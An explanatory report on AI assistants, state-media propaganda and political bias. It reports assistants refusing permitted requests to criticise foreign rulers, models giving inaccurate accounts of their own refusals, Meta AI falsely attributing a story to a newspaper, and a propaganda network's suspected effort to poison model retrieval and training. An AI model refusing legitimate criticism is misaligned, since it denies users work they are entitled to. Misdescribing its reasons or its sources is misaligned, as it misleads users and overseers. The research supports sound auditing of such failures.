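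A model's answer can change with its definition of a term, even when the facts it gives stay the same. Policy Genome asked Grok 4.6 whether France's National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party, is pro-Russian. In all five rounds, Grok began with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French. Both versions acknowledged the party's ties to Russia, but the French answers defined "pro-Russian" more narrowly, such as acting for the Kremlin. Scoring only the first word would make the answers look contradictory, although they disagree much less about the facts.

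The question of who is responsible for continuing the war is similarly ambiguous. Mistral's answer that Ukraine shares responsibility "for resisting" is defensible if the question is about causes, since the fighting would probably stop if Ukraine surrendered. If the question is about blame, the answer blames both the country that invaded and the country defending itself. Claude assigned the main responsibility to Russia because Russia could withdraw at any time. The two answers may rest on the same facts but different interpretations of the question.

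The larger tests combine these kinds of question in one score. The Estonian benchmark includes the false claim that Ukrainians have no distinct identity, but also the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastward, and historians still argue about what Western diplomats told Soviet leaders in 1990. The 20 statements in *Geopolitical Divisions* range from Crimea's borders to Russia's motives. To get a balance of zero on the Crimea pair, a model would have to treat Russia's claim as equal to Ukraine's, so zero would not be a neutral result. The 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian is easier to interpret than either language's score, because only the language of the statements changed.

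## State media as a source cited by AI search

An assistant that searches the web depends on the pages it finds, as when Lapathoniia relied on a Quora article. In some languages and on some subjects, many of those pages come from state media.

### How an assistant finds and cites pages

An assistant with web search usually works in four steps. The model first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the assistant's software copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to some of the pages.

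A page's rank depends heavily on how closely it matches the question. Many systems convert the question and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then choose the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This measures whether a page is about the same subject as the question, but not whether it is true. An article that repeats a false rumour in detail can match a question about the rumour better than a careful article on the wider subject.

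State media have an advantage in AI search because they publish a lot, usually without paywalls, while many independent publishers block AI companies' crawlers. This advantage matters most in data voids, which are subjects on which a search returns few or no reliable pages. If a state news agency is the only outlet to report a border incident in a language with few speakers, an assistant may have nothing else to cite.

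Users of AI search see less of the sources than they would in an ordinary search. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* notes that traditional search engines guide people to news sites, whereas AI search tools repackage the information. By one recent estimate, people click on about one AI citation in twenty. The citations also don't always show where an answer came from. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public radio network NPR, mentions a study of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims.

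### Citations compared with traffic

In October 2026, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* compared the news outlets that AI systems cite with the outlets that people visit. It used two collections of citations. The larger one, from the search marketing company Ahrefs, covers citations by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews, mostly for questions in English. The smaller one, Search Arena, contains real users' questions to versions of Perplexity, Gemini and GPT, and about 40% of those questions are not in English.

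In the larger collection, citations were more concentrated than traffic. The study measured concentration by adding up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares, so one outlet with 100% would score 10,000 and two with 50% each would score 5,000. In the median country, Grok's citation score was 1.23 times the traffic score, and Gemini's was 2.08 times. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. An outlet that AI systems cite often can therefore reach more people than its own traffic would indicate.

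AI search tools did not cite state-controlled outlets disproportionately often in this mainly English collection. Across 26 countries, the median ratio of these outlets' share of citations to their share of traffic ranged from 0.50 with Copilot to 0.99 with Grok. The median ratios for independent public-service outlets were even lower, from 0.01 with Gemini to 0.69 with Grok, but they cover only 15 countries and are very uncertain.

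In Search Arena, the study found 2,961 citations to domestic outlets in 16 countries when people asked in their country's own language. In these citations, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. For example, state-controlled outlets with 10% of a country's news traffic would receive about 10% of the citations, and commercial outlets with the same share would receive about 6%. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English.

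| Country | Citations to domestic outlets | To state-controlled outlets | Share of citations | Share of news traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 22.5% | 28.7% |
| China | 689 | 158 | 22.9% | 16.8% |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Czechia | 55 | 11 | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0% | 3.5% |

Russia and China account for 391 of the 426 citations to state-controlled outlets in the ten countries with the most data. In Russia, AI systems cited those outlets less than their traffic would predict, but cited large commercial outlets even less. The ratio of 1.65 may therefore partly reflect paywalls and crawler blocks at commercial outlets, a possibility the study did not test. The topics people ask about could also matter, since people who write in Russian may ask more often about decisions that Russian state agencies report first.

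The researchers warn that Search Arena covers so few of their outlets that any statistical claim based on it is difficult to defend, and they present their findings on AI as hypotheses for later work. With each country counted once instead of all citations pooled, the median state-controlled share of citations across ten countries was 2.71 times the share of traffic, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 9.87. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence of a language gap for Russia and China, but very little about other countries.

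### Answers based on one claimant's media

A citation doesn't show that the page changed the answer. The experiment by Li and colleagues on disputed territories, 251 in all, tested this directly by controlling which state media articles a model could retrieve. Besides factuality (agreement with Wikipedia) and consistency across languages, it measured geopolitical bias. This third measure compares agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory (C) with agreement in the other claimants' languages (N):

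bias = (C − N) / N

If answers agreed with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% of the time in the other languages, the bias would be 100%.

In one version of the experiment, the search covered only media from the country whose language the question was in. A question about Crimea drew on Russian outlets when asked in Russian and Ukrainian outlets when asked in Ukrainian. When the retrieved articles were in English, the bias exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Li and colleagues suggest that the articles governments write for foreigners may be more slanted, or that models adopt a slant more readily from English text, but they did not separate the two explanations.

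In the other version, the model retrieved articles from a pool of all the claimants' media, which made answers more consistent but less factual. Pooling also reduced the bias for every model, whether the articles were in English or in the claimants' own languages. Across both versions, retrieving state media reduced factuality in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and improved it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved it in 7 of 8 combinations.

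That last comparison favours Wikipedia, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia. The fall in factuality still shows that including sources from every government does not replace an independent source. Two governments can both be wrong about a territory, and a model given only their arguments has to choose between them.

The four models, which also included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all date from 2024, and Li and colleagues leave tests of newer models to later work. The database contained only state media, whereas a real search would usually also return private newspapers and reference works. The experiment is closest to real conditions in languages such as Turkmen, where one state's outlets supply much of the available news.

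### The Pravda network

State media text can also reach assistants through sites that hide its origin. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month. The French agency Viginum traced the sites to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

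Several research groups suspected that the Pravda network's real audience was AI systems, because it published so much text for so few readers. They called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming": filling the web with propaganda so that language models absorb or retrieve it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation by DFRLab, a group that tracks online influence campaigns, found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's articles as sources. This gives the propaganda another route into language models, because AI companies commonly train them on Wikipedia.

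NewsGuard tested ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The assistants repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

NewsGuard's figures don't prove its claim that the Pravda network had "infected" the assistants. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those 56 refuted the claim. So at least 95 of the false answers didn't link to the network, although two of the assistants never cite sources. The claims also appeared on other sites, because Pravda copies its material from elsewhere.

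Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the explanation more directly. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about well-known claims (for example, whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine), and five were about details found only in Pravda stories (for example, whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia).

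Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, and nearly all were in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the five obscure ones. Four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from known disinformation outlets, but about a third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gave it undeserved credibility.

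Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of questions. They conclude that the assistants cited the sites because nobody else had written about the claims. But this test does not fully separate the two explanations, because deliberate flooding would also produce links mainly on obscure subjects, where a network that publishes millions of articles would have the least competition and so the most influence. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target such data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

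The operators of the Pravda network may well have had AI systems in mind and still have had little success, so the dispute is partly about two different questions. The evidence for success is limited to narrow subjects. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), asked four assistants about broader subjects such as peace talks and refugees, and only two links in all the answers led to the network. None of these tests shows whether the network has changed what models learn in training, because an assistant with web search can find the articles when a user asks the question.

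### Russian sources in ordinary answers

ISD found many more links to other Russian sources. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in each of five languages: English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the 300 answers cited at least one Russian state-attributed source. Such sources include government websites and state-controlled outlets such as RT, many of them under EU sanctions, and sites with covert links to the state. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and Gemini the fewest.

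The language of the question made little difference. This may seem to contradict the citation study, but independent media publish a great deal in all five languages ISD tested, and Russian was not one of them. The Russian sources cited in answers to Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English, the type of text that had the strongest effect in the experiment on disputed territories.

The sources cited varied by subject. Nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited a Russian state-attributed source, while answers about war crimes more often relied on United Nations press releases and Reuters. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids, where few reliable sources are available, may explain the difference.

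A list of banned sites would catch only some of this material. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, but the link led to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. Grok cited posts on X by RT journalists and by influencers who often share RT's content, and ISD did not count the influencers as state-attributed. NewsGuard describes the same problem with Pravda, which keeps adding new web addresses.

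### Why the rates differ

The results of these tests range from 5% to about a third, and later tests add to the spread. Each percentage measures something different.

| Test | Answers | Style of question | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | Neutral, leading and designed to mislead | Answers that repeated a false claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
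| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Neutral, with a request for "yes" or "no" | Answers that confirmed a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | Neutral, biased and malicious | Answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 180 | Neutral and leading | Answers that did not fully refute a false claim | about 25% |

The wording of questions affected the results of ISD's test. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. In one neutral question, ISD asked whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. In the malicious version, it asked for examples of men being grabbed off the street, which Russian state media supply in large numbers. ISD's headline figure is therefore higher than it would have been with neutral questions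 alone.

Most people probably don't ask questions designed to produce propaganda, so the figure for neutral questions better reflects ordinary use. Leading questions are still realistic, because someone who has already seen a false story may ask why the event happened rather than whether it did.

The scoring method can change a result even when the answers stay the same. NewsGuard's June audit of 11 assistants (2025) found false information in 94 of 330 answers, or 28%. Another 38 answers neither repeated nor refuted the claim. NewsGuard counted these as failures too and reported a "fail rate" of 40%. An assistant that declined every question would have a fail rate of 100% by this method, but 0% in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, which counted only answers that supported a false claim.

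How refusals were treated mattered less once assistants stopped refusing. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found later that year that the assistants answered every prompt, partly because they had gained web search. They also repeated more falsehoods during breaking news and sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established newspapers for the real ones. Web search helps with recent events, but reliable reports are scarcest in the first hours after an event.

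Scorers can also disagree about how to treat caveats. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful answer. A more lenient scorer might have given credit for the caveat, but a user who stopped reading after the first paragraph would have been misinformed.

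### Assistants compared with ordinary search

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared how often AI assistants and ordinary search engines would mislead users, which none of the 2025 tests had done. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude one neutral and one leading question in English about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. NPR also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three displayed.

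The assistants refuted the false claims about three-quarters of the time. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six assistants and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

NPR compared assistants with search engines by counting only complete failures. An assistant failed if it did not challenge the false claim at any point. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. This rule was lenient toward search engines, since one good link near the bottom of the page was enough to pass, yet the assistants still failed less often. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search results did, so their advantage probably came from how they used the sources. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition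 appeared to originate from Chinese state media.

The AI summaries did worse than both. They refuted the claims more than half the time, but failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually refuted the claims. Bing's usually did not, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. This matters because people who use a search engine see the summaries without choosing to ask an assistant.

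Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The first point is fair, because a test made entirely of false claims cannot measure how often users see propaganda in everyday searches. The test also doesn't show that assistants have improved since March 2025, because NPR used newer claims and left out the requests designed to produce misinformation, which alone could explain the lower failure rate.

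In the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to refute a claim than in answers that succeeded, which is some sign that bad sources lead to bad answers. However, some claims were obscure, which could explain both the poor sources and the poor answers. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. Publishers that block AI crawlers keep their fact-checks out of that data.

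## How assistants treat foreign rulers and their own home country

Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (16 July 2026). The finding comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Board member Nic Suzor led the research with staff members Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver. Meta funds the board through a trust, and one of the models tested was Meta's, but the board says the company had no role in the study.

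### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

In March 2026 the researchers sent seven requests in English to ten models from six companies. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for text that justified or joked about violence. The requests covered ten countries. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each country the requests named four targets, such as "the King", the king by name, a ruling institution and the government as a whole. The researchers sent every request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

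On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for criticism in the permissive countries and 34% in the restrictive ones. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal. The board gives figures for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
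| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap is large for some models and absent for others. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The 95% confidence interval is wide (2.8 to 27), as expected with a sample of ten countries.

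The Associated Press example comes from the flyer requests that named a leader. This table shows how many of the five attempts each model refused:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
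| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | not reported | 5 | 5 |

The researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, rather than through the model companies' apps. They switched off the optional content filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. An app with its own filters and system prompt could refuse more often.

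For the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked four of the companies about the research. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

### Law, caution, training text or the user's safety

The board says it cannot determine why the models refused. The models often gave reasons, but a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to criticise Erdoğan, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but then wrote every flyer requested against Trump.

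Local insult laws explain some of the pattern. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch, in almost all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. But Gemini and Llama wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, although Turkey also enforces insult laws. Claude mostly refused to criticise the president of Taiwan, although such criticism is legal both there and in Australia, where the requests came from.

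Other models' refusals about Taiwan don't fit the legal explanation either. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests for criticism about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive countries. The board's table of results for Taiwan seems to have swapped the Gemini and DeepSeek rows, because the averages match the figures in its text only if the rows are switched. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Several models may treat anything near the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive, whichever government the user wants to criticise.

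General caution about politics raises refusals for every country, so it explains GPT-5.2's nearly equal rates and much of Opus 4.1's reluctance. It does not explain why a model refuses no requests about Britain but 30% of those about restrictive countries. The models also declined 41% of opinion questions for both groups of countries, which is further evidence against general caution as the cause of the gap.

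Training text could teach a model that criticizing certain rulers is dangerous or improper. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School told the Associated Press that AI systems inherit inequalities in who can produce and suppress information at scale. The Oversight Board suspects that associations learned from training text cause the weaker differences and that later training causes the consistent ones. Results from Google's two models support the suspicion about later training. The models probably learned from similar text, yet Gemini 3 Flash wrote everything requested and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

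Concern for the user's safety may explain several results that the other explanations don't. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and someone handing out a flyer can be arrested. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick advised against supporting any of the restrictive authorities, usually citing human rights, but it also advised against protesting in all five countries. A model that favored those governments would be unlikely to give these answers.

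The flyer request said there was a protest in the country but did not say where the user was. Concern for safety would have been reasonable if the user was in Riyadh, but a Saudi exile in Brisbane would have received the same refusal. The board did not repeat the request with the user's location stated, which would have helped to separate concern for safety from deference to the law.

### Favour toward the developer's own country

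A model can protect foreign rulers without favouring those of its home country. On the board's opinion questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, while Grok 4 Fast favoured the American authorities in 1 of 31.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) found a similar asymmetry. In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, foreign relations, human rights and the environment. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively and Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. Only DeepSeek rated Xi positively, especially in simplified Chinese, but it still rated Macron higher. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron more favorably than the other models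 did. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly while its owner was attacking him.

DeepSeek favours Xi more than other models do, but it does not put him above every foreign leader. It also gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings of the countries and regions tested.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to accept false claims about that leader. They used only GPT-4o and DeepSeek. They told each model how favourably to view each of the six leaders, then asked how far it agreed with one flattering and one damaging false claim about that leader. The flattering claim about Xi was that Putin knelt before him in Moscow, and the damaging one was that Xi was under house arrest during a coup.

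Both models agreed more with the flattering claims when the researchers assigned them a more favourable view of the leader. The assigned view had much less effect on GPT-4o's agreement with damaging claims, and DeepSeek rejected damaging claims about Xi and Macron whatever view it was assigned. Safeguards against abusive content may block attacks on a leader but let false praise through, which would suit a government that wants to look good abroad. Because the researchers supplied the favourable view, the experiment shows that an assigned attitude can affect whether a model agrees with factual claims, but not that DeepSeek's own view of Xi leads it to accept falsehoods about him.

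Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, a study led from MIT, had models complete the questionnaire behind the RSF press freedom index. Early in 2025, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5, Mistral Large and Falcon 180B each answered 117 questions about each of 180 countries. All six rated most countries as less free than RSF's experts did, and they underrated the freest countries most. The researchers estimated home bias with this equation:

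score = α × home + β × model + γ × (home × model) + country effect + error

"Home" is 1 for the model's own country and 0 for the others. "Model" is 1 for a score from the model and 0 for one from RSF. The home bias, γ, is how many more points a model gives its own country, relative to RSF's score, than it gives other countries. If a model scored other countries 17 points below RSF on average and its own country 9 points below, γ would be 8.

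| Model | Home country | Home bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 11.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | United States | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 8.1 |
| Mistral Large | France | 2.3 |
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 1.9 |

The researchers count five of the six models as biased toward their home countries, by 7% to 260% more than expected. Mistral is the exception, though the paper reports its result inconsistently, as weakly positive in the text and negative in a chart.

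GPT-4's bias toward the United States only partly offsets its usual harshness, so it probably still underrates press freedom there. DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points higher than RSF did. Home bias may not explain all of that gap, because the models underrate unfree countries less than free ones and the equation doesn't account for a country's level of freedom. But Gemini and Falcon rated China harshly, so a general leniency toward unfree countries can't explain the whole Chinese result. Leaving out the level of freedom would also make the American models' home bias look too small.

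### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the official UN languages that each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then judged how positive its own description was. The researchers chose this indirect method because models answer direct questions about opinions inconsistently. The group, based mainly at Ghent University, shares several members with the team that studied refusals by 14 models. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

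Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities, while Chinese models were particularly critical of China's critics. The contrast was greatest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

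Nationality explains only part of this. Gemini leaned toward progressive values and Grok toward conservative nationalism, though both are American. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen had a more international outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so the scores reflect both its writing and its grading. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

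All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and evidence on newer ones is scarce. The Oversight Board's opinion questions are a partial check from March 2026. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias in language models to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Pretraining can also contribute, since researchers slanted a model by adding scripted Chinese news at that stage.

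### What assistants get right about fifteen countries

An assistant that refuses to write a flyer may still explain how a ruler governs. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, tested this more ordinary use for the research centre that runs State Media Monitor. During 2025, evaluators put short, neutral questions in English and local languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. The questions covered 30 subjects in 15 countries, from elections in Egypt to healthcare in Romania. One group of experts wrote reference texts, and another scored the assistants' answers from 1 to 5.

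The experts found the answers largely sound. National averages for neutrality ranged from 3.75 to 4.69, and averages for factual accuracy were also mostly high. The assistants explained institutions, laws and long-term problems well, and did best on social policy, such as Britain's National Health Service. Several described online police entrapment and forced medical examinations in detail when asked about gay and transgender rights in Egypt.

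Egypt tied with Brazil for the highest accuracy, at 4.38, despite its government's control of the press. International organisations have documented abuses there for decades, and no single government controls what people publish in Arabic. Both facts would limit the influence of Egyptian state media on a model.

The weaknesses were mostly omissions. Answers about Egyptian elections noted the dominance of the president and the army, but some said little about the disqualification or imprisonment of challengers. Answers about Saudi Arabia set out the formal structure of the monarchy but were more guarded about coercion. Leaving out a scandal is poor evidence of deference to a government, though, because answers about Romanian healthcare, where no ruler needed protecting, also largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate the news there.

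The study did not cover China, Russia, Thailand or the United States, so it did not measure home bias in the American and Chinese assistants it tested. It also used only neutral requests for information, which are much easier to satisfy than a request for a protest flyer.

### Foreign coverage in national newspapers

Newspapers also judge foreign events from their own country's point of view. In a 1991 article in the *Journal of Communication*, Robert Entman compared American coverage of two attacks on airliners. Leading outlets presented a Soviet fighter's downing of a Korean plane in 1983 as a moral outrage, and a US Navy ship's downing of an Iranian plane in 1988 as a technical failure. The models' descriptions of political figures differ in a similar way. Models from California describe Hong Kong's opposition more favorably, and models from Beijing describe North Korea's leaders more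 favorably.

The American models' negative ratings of Trump still fit the comparison with national media. Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that American journalists tend to report views within the range of debate among politicians and officials. Since that debate includes fierce criticism of any president, journalists can attack the president and still think well of the country's institutions. Similarly, GPT-4o rated Trump negatively, and the earlier GPT-4 was lenient about American press freedom.

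Newspapers also give more space to some countries than to others. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed in 1965 that events in powerful nations are more likely to become news. Dragomir and colleagues found a similar imbalance in assistants, which gave full answers about Britain but referred vaguely to "long-standing tensions" in West Papua.

The refusals in the Oversight Board's study do not fit this pattern. A London newspaper can mock Thailand's king at far less risk than a Bangkok newspaper can, and Thai readers who want such criticism have to look abroad for it. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, both made in the United States, mostly declined to write criticism of him.

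## Disclosure and oversight of state-linked assistants

Newspapers published in the European Union have to tell their readers who owns them, but a company doesn't have to disclose that its assistant declines to criticise the Thai king. The Oversight Board needed 13,524 answers to find such patterns. Four sets of European rules are relevant to this gap in disclosure: the European Media Freedom Act, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the sanctions on Russian state media. Only the AI Act has rules written for language models.

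### Media law and editorial responsibility

The Media Freedom Act has applied across the EU since August 2025. Article 6 requires media companies to name the owners who can influence their strategy, including any state or public body. They must also publish what they earn each year from state advertising and from advertising by public authorities outside the EU. MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers* explains that readers need this information to form their own opinions, and that disclosing it limits interference with editors.

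Article 5 protects public-service media. Governments must appoint managers by open procedures and may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, and a court can review the dismissal. Funding must be adequate and predictable. An independent body must monitor compliance with these rules and publish its findings.

These duties apply only to companies with editorial responsibility, which the act defines as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications. An assistant's answer is probably not a programme or a press publication, and no editor selects it. The act therefore probably doesn't cover PLLuM, a language model provided by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. If PLLuM were a public broadcaster, Poland would have to guarantee its editorial independence from the ministry.

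AI companies also lack the protection of Article 4, which forbids governments to interfere in the editorial decisions of media companies. A minister who pressed an AI company to soften its assistant's answers about a corruption case might break other laws, but probably not Article 4.

Many governments have yet to apply the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) properly even to newspapers. *EMFA's first birthday with a broken promise to journalists*, published by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS, reports that the European Federation of Journalists counts four countries that have done so and 23 that lag behind. Brooks (2026), writing for the civil liberties group Liberties, reports that opaque media ownership remained widespread in 2025. *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD* (Barki, 2026) reports that the Commission has also opened a case against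 Hungary, partly over interference with editorial freedom. Hungary later reformed its public broadcaster, which suspended its programmes for a few hours in mid-2026 to air an apology and a promise of independence, according to the legal newsletter IRIS.

In *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026), the national regulators on the European Media Board ask the Commission to revise the audiovisual rules to reflect hybrid services and to make "services of general interest" easier to find, including in AI-driven interfaces. This could bring more public-service reporting into assistants' answers, but where the state controls the public broadcaster, it could bring in state-controlled news.

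### Training-data summaries

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must give the names of their crawlers and list the domains from which they collected the most text. A complete list of domains could show whether Xinhua or the Russian agency TASS was a major source.

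Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries. None named the websites its developer had crawled, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most developers mentioned Common Crawl but not which version, so researchers couldn't look up the pages.

By 2 December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. It grades each summary from A+ to F:

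| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B | Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs | B+ | C+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Both publicly funded models in the table score better than the commercial ones, although a ministry that publishes its sources could still slant its model. By August, AIAL had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs, but the December list has none from Alibaba or Moonshot. AIAL also could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models that rated statements about the Ukraine war in 112 languages.

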